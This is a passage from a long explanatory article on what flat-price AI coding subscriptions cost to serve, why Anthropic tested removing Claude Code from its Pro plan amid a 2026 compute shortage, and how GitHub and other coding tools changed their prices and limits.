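Some developers on Hacker News described having that kind of influence. At one company, developers had pushed for Claude when management would have settled for GitHub Copilot. Another commenter had persuaded a team to leave the coding tool Cursor for Claude and was now telling it to move to Codex. If enough employers followed such advice, Anthropic could lose far more than the $20 subscriptions were worth. But companies can take months to change suppliers, so the late-May revenue figure would have included few of those losses.

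## What it costs to serve a coding agent on a flat monthly price

How much a cancelled Pro subscription hurts Anthropic depends on what the subscriber had been costing it. For one subscriber in one month, the calculation is:

*margin = price − (tokens used × cost of serving one token)*

The margin is what remains of the subscription price after the cost of serving the user, and it goes toward the company's other expenses, such as salaries and training new models. Suppose that serving a million tokens costs Anthropic 50 cents (an invented figure). A Pro subscriber who uses 10 million tokens in a month costs $5 to serve, which leaves a margin of $15 from the $20 price. One who uses 100 million costs $50, and Anthropic loses $30. Anthropic breaks even at 40 million tokens.

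Anthropic sets the price, but subscribers decide how many tokens to use within their usage limits. Chatbot users use fewer tokens because they have to type each question, while a coding agent can keep sending requests when its user is away. The cost of serving a token is an average, since output takes more computing than input and a large model takes more than a small one.

### How a few heavy users decide the average

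Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month, for a total of $2,000. If 90 of them cost $5 a month to serve and the other ten cost $200 each, the total cost is $2,450, and the company loses $450 a month. It makes $15 on each of the 90 light users, or $1,350, but loses $1,800 on the ten heavy users.

Raising the price to $25 could increase the company's loss, even though the average subscriber here costs only $24.50 to serve. Light users get the least from the plan and are the most likely to leave when the price rises. If 30 of them leave, the company collects $1,750 from the remaining 70 subscribers and spends $2,300 serving them, so its loss grows to $550.

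A usage limit works better because it affects only heavy users. If the limit caps each subscriber's cost at $100 a month, the company's total cost falls to $1,450 and it makes a profit of $550, while the other 90 subscribers notice no change. Anthropic's weekly limits of August 2025 followed this pattern, since the company expected them to affect fewer than 5% of users.

The limit caps the loss on each subscriber but does not remove it. In the example, a heavy user at the limit still costs five times what they pay. The limit would have to be $20 to guarantee that no subscriber costs more than they pay, and that would cut heavy users to a tenth of their former use.

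A limit aimed at the heaviest users also stops being enough if ordinary users start using more. Suppose 20 of the light users start running agents and each cost $50 a month. They are well under the $100 limit, but the total cost rises to $2,350 and the company loses money again. Avasare described this kind of change when he wrote that each subscriber was using Claude far more than before. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes also noted that consumers were using more tokens per task, and predicted "the removal of the subscription service" in favour of charging by use.

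### One question and one coding session at list prices

In April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25. These list prices were the same as those of the 4.5 versions.

A chat question with 1,000 tokens of input, including the accompanying instructions, and a 500-token answer costs about one cent at Sonnet's list prices (0.3 cents for the input and 0.75 cents for the output).

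Now take a coding session of 40 steps, in which the model rereads about 60,000 tokens of instructions, code and earlier messages at each step and writes 500 tokens. Without caching, the list price is:

- **Input:** 40 × 60,000 = 2.4 million tokens, at $3 per million, or $7.20.
- **Output:** 40 × 500 = 20,000 tokens, at $15 per million, or $0.30.

The session comes to $7.50, about 700 times as much as the chat question, and 96% of it is for reading.

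Most of that reading is repetition. When a model processes a text, it computes intermediate results for every token, and a server that keeps those results does not have to compute them again for the next request. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text in this way for five minutes, and a tenth of the normal price each time the model rereads it. Each rereading restarts the five minutes. If the 60,000 tokens stay the same throughout, the session now costs:

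- **Storing the text at the first step:** 60,000 tokens at $3.75 per million, or $0.225.
- **Rereading it at the other 39 steps:** 2.34 million tokens at $0.30 per million, or $0.702.
- **Output:** $0.30, as before.

The total is about $1.23, a saving of 84%. It is still more than 100 times the price of the chat question.

| Work | List price with Sonnet 4.6 | Number that use up $20 | List price with Opus 4.7 | Number that use up $20 |
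|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat question | $0.01 | About 1,900 | $0.02 | About 1,100 |
| 40-step session without caching | $7.50 | 2.7 | $12.50 | 1.6 |
| 40-step session with caching | $1.23 | 16 | $2.05 | 10 |

At list prices, a subscriber would have to ask more than 60 questions every day of the month to use $20 worth of chat, but could use $20 worth of Claude Code in less than one session per working day.

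In a real session the conversation grows, so 60,000 tokens is better treated as an average, and storing each step's new text would add perhaps 15 cents. Interruptions add more to the cost. If the user leaves for ten minutes, the stored text expires, and the next step costs 22.5 cents for input instead of 1.8 cents. If a developer spent more than five minutes checking every step, the session would cost $9.30, more than without caching, because each step would incur the higher price of storing the text again.

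### How much list-price value a subscription can hold

In mid-2025 Anthropic estimated that a Pro subscriber could send 10 to 40 Claude Code prompts in five hours. If each prompt sets off a 40-step session, the lower figure is the safer guide, and ten sessions come to roughly $12 at list prices. Someone who filled one five-hour window on each of 21 working days would use about $258 worth in a month, almost 13 times the price of the plan. The weekly limit might stop them before they reached that total.

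The Register, a British technology news site, similarly wrote that subscribers can pay a tenth or less of the value of the tokens they use. GitHub has said that a few requests can cost more than the monthly price of its own plans.

At The Register's ratio, a $200 subscriber could use $2,000 or more worth of Claude a month at list price. Anthropic's own limits give a similar estimate. In 2025, it told most subscribers to the $200 plan to expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 a week. If each hour includes one 40-step session, that allowance is worth roughly $1,300 to $2,600 a month at list price. An agent working without pauses could complete several sessions an hour, so the maximum may have been higher.

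Few subscribers use their full allowance. Anthropic's 2025 Claude Code documentation gave an average cost of $6 per developer per day under API billing, with 90% of users below $12. Over 21 working days, $6 a day comes to $126 a month. If the average Pro subscriber used Claude Code as much as these developers, Anthropic would be supplying usage worth about six times the plan's price at API list prices.

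That comparison probably overstates the average Pro subscriber's use. Developers whose employers pay by the token are mostly professionals who write code all day, while Pro also attracts students, hobbyists and people who mainly want the chatbot. On the other hand, billing by the token gives developers a reason to economise that a flat price doesn't.

### Why list price is not cost

Anthropic may lose less than $238 on a subscriber who pays $20 for usage worth $258 at list price. The list price is what Anthropic charges other customers, and it has to cover research, staff and any profit as well as the chips and electricity used to answer requests.

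Whether Anthropic loses money on a subscriber depends on how much it costs to serve the tokens, as a fraction of their list price. If serving costs the full list price, $20 pays for 16 of the cached Sonnet sessions above. If it costs half, $20 pays for about 33, and if it costs a tenth, about 163. So The Register's ratio does not by itself show that Anthropic loses money on anyone. A subscriber who uses tokens with a list price of ten times the plan's price is unprofitable only if serving them costs more than a tenth of that list price.

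List prices also change for reasons unrelated to what a subscriber does. By November 2026 the mid-range model was Sonnet 5.5, which Sacra, an investment research firm, lists in its profile *Anthropic* at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the caching discounts stayed the same, the 40-step session would cost 82 cents, and $20 would buy 24 sessions instead of 16. A new model may also need fewer tokens for the same job. In October, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Both changes lower the list-price value of a subscriber's work, but we can't tell from them how much Anthropic's own costs fell.

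Even if the objection is right, heavy use can still be expensive to serve. The $258 subscriber would be profitable only if serving them cost less than 8% of list price. The company's accounts give some idea of whether its costs are that low.

### What the prospectus shows about compute costs

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, six months after the test. An amendment a week later, *S-1/A-1*, extended the accounts to the end of September.

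The table combines quarterly results from three reports on the filings: one by Sacra, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter compute expense and operating result are the totals minus the later quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
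|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | About $1.40 | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | Loss of $0.6 billion |

In early 2025, Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). By the time of the test, about a year later, it was earning far more per dollar of compute, but it had just finished a quarter with a large operating loss.

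The expense column includes the cost of training new models as well as serving customers, so Sacra warns against reading the ratio as a profit margin on serving. In the quarter of the test, all of Anthropic's compute came to 48 cents per dollar of revenue, which is a rough upper limit on the average cost of serving customers. PitchBook (2026), another research firm, estimated before the filing that Anthropic kept about 44% of its revenue after the direct costs of its service, which would put those costs at 56 cents per dollar. Either PitchBook counted expenses other than compute or its estimate was too pessimistic.

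If 48 cents per dollar also held for Claude Code on Pro, $20 would cover about 34 of the cached Sonnet sessions a month, or more than one and a half per working day. The subscriber who used $258 of tokens at list price would cost about $124. The true cost should be lower, because some of the 48 cents went to training. It would be lower still if subscribers as a group used tokens worth more at list price than they paid, because each dollar of revenue would then correspond to more than a dollar of tokens at that price.

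It is hard to say how much lower, because the ratio averages over every model and every kind of customer, and a coding session consists mostly of cached rereading, which may be more or less profitable for Anthropic than other work. But for the $258 subscriber to cost Anthropic only $20, serving would have to take less than a sixth of what Anthropic spent on compute per dollar of revenue. Anthropic was probably losing money on the heaviest Pro users and quite possibly making money on the average one.

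### Why one session can have several costs

The cost of compute can vary widely, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to two items. One was a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, which is unrelated to serving customers. The other was $5.0 billion of compute obtained at short notice, about half of the quarter's compute expense. Anthropic said that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

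Under its long contracts, Anthropic pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Tully found that it could not cancel 70% of its main infrastructure agreements, measured by value. If some of that capacity would otherwise be idle at three in the morning, a Pro subscriber's session at that hour adds very little to Anthropic's costs. The same session on a busy afternoon may force Anthropic to rent more capacity at the higher price, or to turn away a customer who would have paid list price.

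When a subscriber uses capacity that an API customer would have paid for, list price is a reasonable measure of the cost to Anthropic. It is the revenue Anthropic gives up, not the amount it spends. Comparing a subscription's price with the API value of its tokens assumes that such a customer exists.

### What heavy Claude Code customers spend

Anthropic also disclosed that Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. The top 5% of Enterprise users who did use it spent about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese article on the filing. That is up to about $1,500 a month each.

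Sacra reports that Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan charges for usage at API rates on top of a monthly fee per person, so its customers actually pay the list price of their usage, unlike individual subscribers. A developer who did $1,500 of work a month on that plan would pay, for usage alone, 7.5 times the price of the most expensive individual plan and 75 times the price of Pro. A Pro subscriber working at that rate would soon reach a limit, but the limits may be holding back demand on that scale.

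This comparison sets an average against a top group, so it exaggerates the difference between typical users of the two kinds. It also comes from the summer after the test, when Anthropic had newer models. The typical Enterprise developer presumably falls between the two figures.

### What the filing leaves out about Pro and Max

In its prospectus, Anthropic divided its revenue into usage-based charges and subscriptions. Subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025 and $3.22 billion in the first half of 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported. By the end of September, subscription revenue for the year had reached $6.9 billion, or 21% of all revenue, according to Sacra. Subscriptions therefore brought in more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, so the dispute in April did not stop them from growing.

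But the subscription total combines Pro and Max with the Team and Enterprise plans for companies. 华尔街见闻 found that Anthropic did not give separate revenue for individuals or say how many paying subscribers it had. The share of revenue from individuals is therefore known only to be below 21%.

Individual subscribers also do not count toward net revenue retention, the measure Anthropic uses to show growing demand. It compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier. The figure was about 900%, meaning that these customers were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic excluded Pro and Max because a fixed price does not reflect the changes in spending that the measure tracks. For example, a Pro subscriber who goes from one coding session a month to 30 still pays $20.

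Sacra reports that, excluding those who spent at least $100,000, Anthropic had about 40 million customers in the 12 months to September, and that they accounted for 26% of its revenue. They spent an average of about $230 each, which is close to the price of a year of Pro. The match is probably a coincidence, because the group also includes businesses and developers who pay by the token, and some customers may have paid for only a month or two.

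To calculate the margin on Pro, an outsider would need the number of subscribers, the tokens they used in chat and in Claude Code, and the cost of serving those tokens. Anthropic presumably has these figures, but the published accounts of the filing include none of them.

### When removing Claude Code from Pro would pay

In the A/B test example, 100 people would have paid $20 each for Pro, and revenue held steady if 20 of them took the $100 plan and the rest left. But some of the rest may stay on Pro without Claude Code. Monthly revenue is then:

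*revenue = $100 × number who upgrade + $20 × number who stay on Pro*

If 50 of the 100 subscribers stay on Pro, they bring in $1,000, so ten upgrades to the $100 plan are enough to match the old $2,000, even if the other 40 leave. Every five people who stay on Pro reduce the number of upgrades needed by one. A few upgrades to the $200 plan would reduce it further.

Even if revenue matches the old level, the margin may differ, because the three groups also cost different amounts to serve. The serving costs in the next table are invented.

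| Monthly cost: Pro with Claude Code | Monthly cost: Pro without it | Monthly cost: Max | Margin before removal, 100 buyers | Upgrades needed if the rest leave | Upgrades needed if 50 stay on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $10 | $4 | $50 | $1,000 | 20 | 4 |
| $15 | $4 | $50 | $500 | 10 | 0 |
| $10 | $4 | $80 | $1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| $25 | $4 | $50 | −$500 | 0 | 0 |

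In the second row, a Max subscriber costs five times as much as a Pro subscriber and pays five times as much, so the company still needs 20 upgrades if everyone else leaves. But if 50 people stay on Pro, it needs only four, because each now costs $6 less to serve. In the third row, Pro with Claude Code costs $15, and the company comes out ahead with no upgrades as long as half of the buyers stay. In the last row, the company was losing money on the average buyer and would be better off if all 100 left.

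The fourth row shows how the plan could fail. The people most willing to pay $100 for Claude Code are probably its heaviest users, and Max gives them five times the allowance. If they cost $80 each, Anthropic keeps only $20 per upgrade, and half of the buyers would have to upgrade to make up for the rest leaving.

The averages in the table also don't show which users leave. In the earlier example, the company was losing $450 a month on 90 light users who cost $5 each and ten heavy users who cost $200 each. If the heavy users upgrade to Max at $100 each and keep working as before, the monthly loss on them falls from $1,800 to $1,000. If the light users all stay on Pro for the chatbot, they still contribute $1,350, and the company makes $350. If they all leave, it loses $1,000, more than twice as much as before the removal. The heavy users behave the same way in both cases, so the result in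 this example depends on whether the light users still want a $20 plan without a coding agent.

A single month's margin also leaves out the subscribers who later promote Claude at work. Anthropic says in its prospectus that such developers are a large part of how its business has spread, according to 华尔街见闻. The company records the compute used by free customers as a sales and marketing expense, and it could likewise treat a loss on some Pro subscribers as the cost of finding business customers. If one of the 100 buyers would later have become one of the heaviest Claude Code users on an Enterprise plan, that person's employer might have paid $1,500 a month, three-quarters of what all 100 would have paid for Pro.

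## Why Anthropic ran the test: scarce compute and other explanations

Anthropic needed enough chips to serve its $20 subscribers and the money to pay for those chips. In the week of the test, the company told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

### Signs of the shortage

Customers experienced the strain as outages. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the Claude API worked 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99% typical of established cloud companies, it would have been down for 13 minutes. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

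Software faults can also cause outages, so low uptime does not prove that a company lacks chips. Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem* reported that OpenAI also struggled to stay above 99% uptime, and that one of OpenAI's infrastructure managers blamed the speed of growth more than the size of the system. A status page that the blogger Alderson reproduced in March showed 99.68% uptime for Claude Code over 30 days, higher than the 98.92% for Anthropic's chatbot website.

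Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave more direct evidence at a developer conference on 6 May. According to VentureBeat, he said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year but had seen 80-fold growth, and "that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute".

Despite the headline of *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains that Amodei's 80-fold figure is an annual rate, equivalent to about tripling every quarter. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, or about 1.8-fold per quarter. Annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the plan implied about $16 billion by the end of March, while Amodei's figure implies about $27 billion. If usage rose in step with revenue, demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had prepared for.

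Growth over a full year was much closer to the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $376 million in the first quarter of 2025. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, about 12 times as much.

Anthropic could not quickly add two-thirds to its capacity. Building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, so the company has to order based on a forecast. Amodei preferred to risk a shortage rather than order more, Fortune (2026) reported in February. He said that if he bought compute for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could stop the company from going bankrupt. Nolan reported that OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep" in an internal memo, though OpenAI is a competitor and had every reason to criticize Anthropic.

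Renting chips at short notice was possible but increasingly expensive. The hourly price of one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08, according to the price index that The Decoder cited. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had raised its prices by more than 20% and now required smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. The head of another cloud company said that buyers had already claimed all the electric power available through 2026.

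Customers also competed with Anthropic's own researchers for compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while computing and infrastructure for research and future models cost $9.7 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes other expenses, because the company's total compute expense for those months was only about $9 billion. Serving customers accounted for little more than a quarter of even that smaller total. Anthropic could presumably have eased the shortage by giving its researchers fewer chips, though that might have delayed its next models.

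### How Anthropic limited and repriced use

Anthropic first tried to move demand to quieter hours by rewarding off-peak use. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled the five-hour usage limit outside peak hours for Free, Pro, Max and Team users, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Peak hours ran from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when it is morning on the American East Coast and afternoon in Europe.

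On 26 March, before that offer ended, Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, announced on X that Free, Pro and Max users would now use up their five-hour limits faster at peak hours. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) quoted his estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the change affected Pro subscribers the most, while only about 2% of Max 20x subscribers would notice a difference.

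The new rule applied during only 30 of the week's 168 hours and the weekly limits stayed the same, so a subscriber who could work in the evening lost nothing. Such a rule would make sense for a company with too few chips in the morning and spare ones at night, but it would be a poor way to fix a plan that was too generous overall.

Anthropic then restricted third-party agents. Some subscribers had connected their Claude plans to OpenClaw, an open-source tool whose agents can run around the clock. Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover such tools, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The change took effect less than a day later, at 3 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic ends free Claude access for third party tools like OpenClaw*. Subscribers could still run Claude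 in OpenClaw if they paid through the API or bought extra usage.

Cherny said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of these tools, and Avasare said much the same about Claude Code less than three weeks later. Cherny also cited capacity, which Anthropic was giving first to customers who used its own products and API. But an OpenClaw agent needs just as much computing power when its owner pays by the token, so the rule saved capacity only if the higher price made people use less. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, said he had urged Anthropic to reconsider.

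Anthropic also changed how large companies pay. The old Enterprise plan cost up to $200 a month per user and included a set amount of usage. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users* reported that Anthropic now charged $20 a month per user plus the cost of usage. Anthropic states on its billing help page that the $20 includes no usage and that it bills every token at standard API rates.

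The new plan is cheaper than a $200 seat for anyone who uses less than $180 of tokens a month. Digital Today reported an estimate by the licensing consultant Fredrik Filipsson that heavy users could cost two to three times as much as before. If a $200 bill tripled to $600, $580 of it would be for tokens. The Team plan, for companies with fewer than 150 users, kept its existing pricing.

Anthropic introduced the new billing for large companies in November 2025, a spokesperson told Gizmodo, which corrected its article. Many customers noticed only in the spring because their old contracts were expiring. The Information broke the story on 14 April, a week before the Pro test, which made the two changes look like parts of one crackdown. Outages did not become frequent until mid-February, so Anthropic had begun to abandon flat prices for large companies before the worst of the shortage. The new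 plan also removes a cap on use, so companies can use as much as they are willing to pay for.

### The decline in Claude Code's quality

During the same weeks, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. On 23 April Anthropic attributed this to three changes of its own, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

1. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
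2. On 26 March it started deleting the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once, when the user came back, but a bug repeated it on every later turn. The model kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
3. On 16 April it instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final reply. One evaluation later showed that this reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

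Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models" and reset every subscriber's usage limits. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, took Anthropic's explanation as confirmation that the complaints were about real problems in the software around the models.

Some users still suspected that Anthropic had been rationing compute. They had some grounds, because a model that thinks and writes less also uses less compute. Cherny had earlier defended the medium setting as a response to users who felt Claude used too many tokens, so saving tokens was at least part of the purpose. Anthropic had also damaged its credibility by implying for weeks, according to Nolan, that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

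Two details count against deliberate rationing. The bug of 26 March made sessions use more compute, because it deleted old reasoning, which changed the text stored on Anthropic's servers and forced them to process much of it again. Anthropic raised the default effort again two weeks before the Pro test, while it was still short of compute, and set an even higher default for Opus 4.7 when it released the model on 16 April.

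The bug may also have led people to overestimate how far Anthropic had cut their limits. In late March some heavy users reported reaching a five-hour limit in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic believes the bug explains reports of limits draining too fast. It released the bug on the day Shihipar announced the peak-hour limits, so users had no way to separate the two effects. PiunikaWeb wrote that users had been complaining for days before his post, so neither effect explains the earliest complaints.

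Anthropic's account also does not explain an earlier complaint. According to Gizmodo, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, wrote that Claude Code had performed worse in February than in January. The earliest of Anthropic's three changes came in March. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February, and it may have behaved differently on her work, but the post-mortem does not cover that.

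### Four explanations for the test

Anthropic and its critics have offered four main explanations, and each leads to different expectations about what Anthropic would do.

| Explanation | Put forward by | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers had outgrown the plans | Avasare | Lasting changes to the plans, even after capacity improves |
| Anthropic lacked compute | Orosz | Cuts that free computing power soon and end when more arrives |
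| Anthropic wanted more revenue | Willison | A small test of whether customers will pay more |
| Investors expected growth | Bowley | Many kinds of restriction, but no halt to sign-ups |

Avasare's explanation fits the Enterprise change well, since Anthropic made that change before the spring outages and kept it. It fits the Pro test less well. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of the year, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue and far below the upper limit of 48 cents estimated earlier. At 15 cents per dollar of list price, the subscriber who used $258 worth of tokens would cost a little under $40, and one who used $126 worth would cost about $19, which the $20 subscription would cover. Anthropic would still lose money on the heaviest users, but it could have lowered their limits rather than take Claude Code away from everyone on the plan.

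The compute shortage makes even that subscriber more expensive to serve, because the same chips could serve an API customer who pays list price. Orosz asked whether capacity problems had caused several of Anthropic's unpopular decisions that spring. He pointed out that taking Claude Code off cheap plans "could look like rate limiting", and that even banning corporate accounts reduced the load.

However, the test would have been almost useless as an emergency measure, because removing Claude Code from 2% of new sign-ups frees a negligible amount of computing power. Even if Anthropic had removed it for every new Pro customer, existing subscribers would have kept it, so the reduction in use would have built up over months. The peak-hour limits immediately affected millions of people, judging by the size of the chatbot's audience. The shortage may explain why Anthropic was interested in a Pro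 plan without Claude Code, but it does not explain why the test began with so few people.

Willison's guess that Anthropic was testing a way to increase its revenue best matches the form of the test. A missing feature gives customers a clear reason to upgrade. So does the seven-day trial that Orosz reported, because customers have started to rely on the tool by the time they lose it. A company that only wanted to save compute would be less keen on upgrades, because they come with a larger usage allowance.

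The possible revenue gain was modest for Anthropic, because most of its revenue came from businesses. But a modest gain is enough to justify testing the change on 2% of sign-ups, particularly if the people running the test did not expect anyone else to notice.

In *Anthropic squeezed three ways*, the blogger Rob Bowley accepted that heavy users cost too much and that compute was scarce, but asked why Anthropic had not simply paused sign-ups. Gmail and the social network Bluesky both limited sign-ups when they were new. Bowley thought a pause was the best way to protect existing users, but that Anthropic could not do so because its valuation depended on rapid growth. Investors might take a pause as a sign that growth was about to slow, just as the company was preparing to go public. Anthropic therefore had to rely on usage limits and put up with outages while heavy users kept arriving.

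A Pro plan without Claude Code would suit a company in that position, because new customers could still sign up and count as growth while using far less compute. GitHub, which did not need to impress investors for a share sale of its own, paused sign-ups for several Copilot plans that same month. OpenAI is a partial counterexample. It also needed investors to believe in its growth, yet it closed its $200 plan to new customers in September. But it kept its cheaper plans open, so it did not test how investors would react if it stopped all new sign-ups.

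Bowley's argument is hard to check because it explains why Anthropic did not close sign-ups, and the company has never said whether it considered doing so. The argument is also compatible with the other three. The most likely explanation is that all four played a part. Agents had made subscribers more expensive, the shortage meant that Anthropic could sell the same compute to someone else for more, pausing sign-ups was unattractive, and the company wanted to find out how many new customers would pay $100. Of these causes, the shortage is the easiest to check, because it eased suddenly two weeks later.

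### More compute and higher limits in May

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. SpaceX had acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal would provide more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity within the month. Data-center companies measure capacity in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run.

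Anthropic had already signed much larger deals, but for capacity that would arrive later. Amazon was to supply up to 5,000 megawatts, including nearly 1,000 by the end of 2026. Google and the chip company Broadcom were to supply another 5,000, starting in 2027. SpaceX could deliver sooner because Colossus 1 already existed and Musk's company had moved its training to a newer site, as he explained in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

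The agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for two clusters of data-center capacity, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That equals the monthly fees of 62.5 million Pro subscribers at $20 each. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly help Pro and Max subscribers, but it is very unlikely to have expected their subscriptions alone to cover the cost.

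On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for Pro, Max, Team and the Enterprise plans that still charged by the seat. It also ended Claude Code's peak-hour limit reductions for Pro and Max, and let API customers send far more requests to its Opus models.

This is strong evidence that scarce compute was behind the peak-hour limits. Anthropic imposed them at the busiest times, said they were meant to manage demand, and removed them once it had secured more chips. The doubled limits also weaken the idea that Pro was simply too cheap. If Anthropic had expected to lose money on most of Pro subscribers' Claude Code use, new capacity would have been a poor reason to allow more of it. But the announcement did not mention an increase in the weekly limits, so Anthropic may have been letting subscribers use the same weekly allowance in fewer sessions.

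Anthropic may have had reasons besides capacity to offer more generous limits that day. It had just admitted to weeks of faults in Claude Code, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and was trying to win over Anthropic's customers. The new limits took effect immediately, while the SpaceX chips were due over the following weeks. But Anthropic also credited its other recent deals, so some extra capacity may already have been available.

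The timing is less informative about the Pro test. Anthropic put Claude Code back on the public pricing page two weeks before the SpaceX announcement, when compute was still scarce, because removing it had caused an uproar. In the week of the announcement, the developer in Orosz's newsletter lost Claude Code at the end of a seven-day trial. If a lack of chips had been the only reason to withhold the tool from some new Pro customers, Anthropic could have given it back to them when it raised limits on 6 May, but its announcement did not mention those customers.

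## How other coding tools changed their prices and limits

GitHub, OpenAI, Cursor and Windsurf also sold coding agents at fixed monthly prices, and each changed its plans in 2026. A company that charges this way has five main options: raise the price, tighten the usage limits, reserve its most expensive models for higher-priced plans, stop accepting new customers, or bill for what each customer uses. Anthropic's test was closest to reserving models for higher-priced plans, except that it reserved a whole tool.

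The options work at different speeds and affect different people. Tighter limits reduce the load on a company's chips the same day and mostly affect heavy users. Closing sign-ups stops new customers from adding to the load but doesn't reduce what existing customers use. If a plan loses its largest model, subscribers have to use models that need less computing or pay for a bigger plan. Raising the price for new customers brings in money only gradually. Usage-based billing stops the company from losing money on heavy users, but customers can no longer count on a predictable bill.

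GitHub used every option except a price rise within six weeks.

### GitHub closes Copilot to new subscribers

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. Its assistant, Copilot, at first suggested how to complete a line of code. By 2026 it also ran agents, using models from Anthropic and other companies. Its paid plans for individuals were Pro, at $10 a month, and Pro+, at $39.

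The first restriction was small. On 10 April, GitHub (2026) stopped offering free trials of Pro because of a rise in abuse. On 20 April, the day before Anthropic's test, GitHub announced much larger changes with immediate effect:

- It closed Pro, Pro+ and the student plan to new subscribers.
- It tightened the usage limits on individual plans, leaving Pro+ with more than five times the limits of Pro.
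- It removed Anthropic's Opus models from Pro. Pro+ kept Opus 4.7 but was to lose the two older versions.

According to The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups*, existing Copilot subscribers could still upgrade, but new users could get only the free plan. On 22 April GitHub also stopped organizations on its Free and Team plans from signing themselves up for Copilot Business.

GitHub blamed agents, as Avasare did a day later. It said that long sessions and parallel agents used far more computing than it had designed the plans for, and that a handful of requests could cost more than a month's subscription. That is easy to believe of the $10 plan, because nine of the cached 40-step Sonnet sessions described earlier would cost $11 at list price, and a user could start each with a single request.

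GitHub Copilot limited usage in two ways at the time. Each plan included a number of premium requests, which determined how many prompts a subscriber could send and to which models. GitHub also capped the tokens a subscriber could use in a session and in a week, and more expensive models used up these caps faster. Subscribers could hit a cap even with plenty of premium requests left, and after reaching the weekly cap they could continue only with a model that Copilot chose for them. GitHub advised people to pick smaller models and run fewer agents in parallel, including through its own /fleet command.

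Subscribers who disliked the changes could cancel before 20 May and get a refund for the current month on monthly plans or the remaining time on annual ones. GitHub had to clarify this policy in mid-May. The Next Web had first reported that people needed to contact GitHub support and would pay nothing for April.

### Charging for tokens instead of requests

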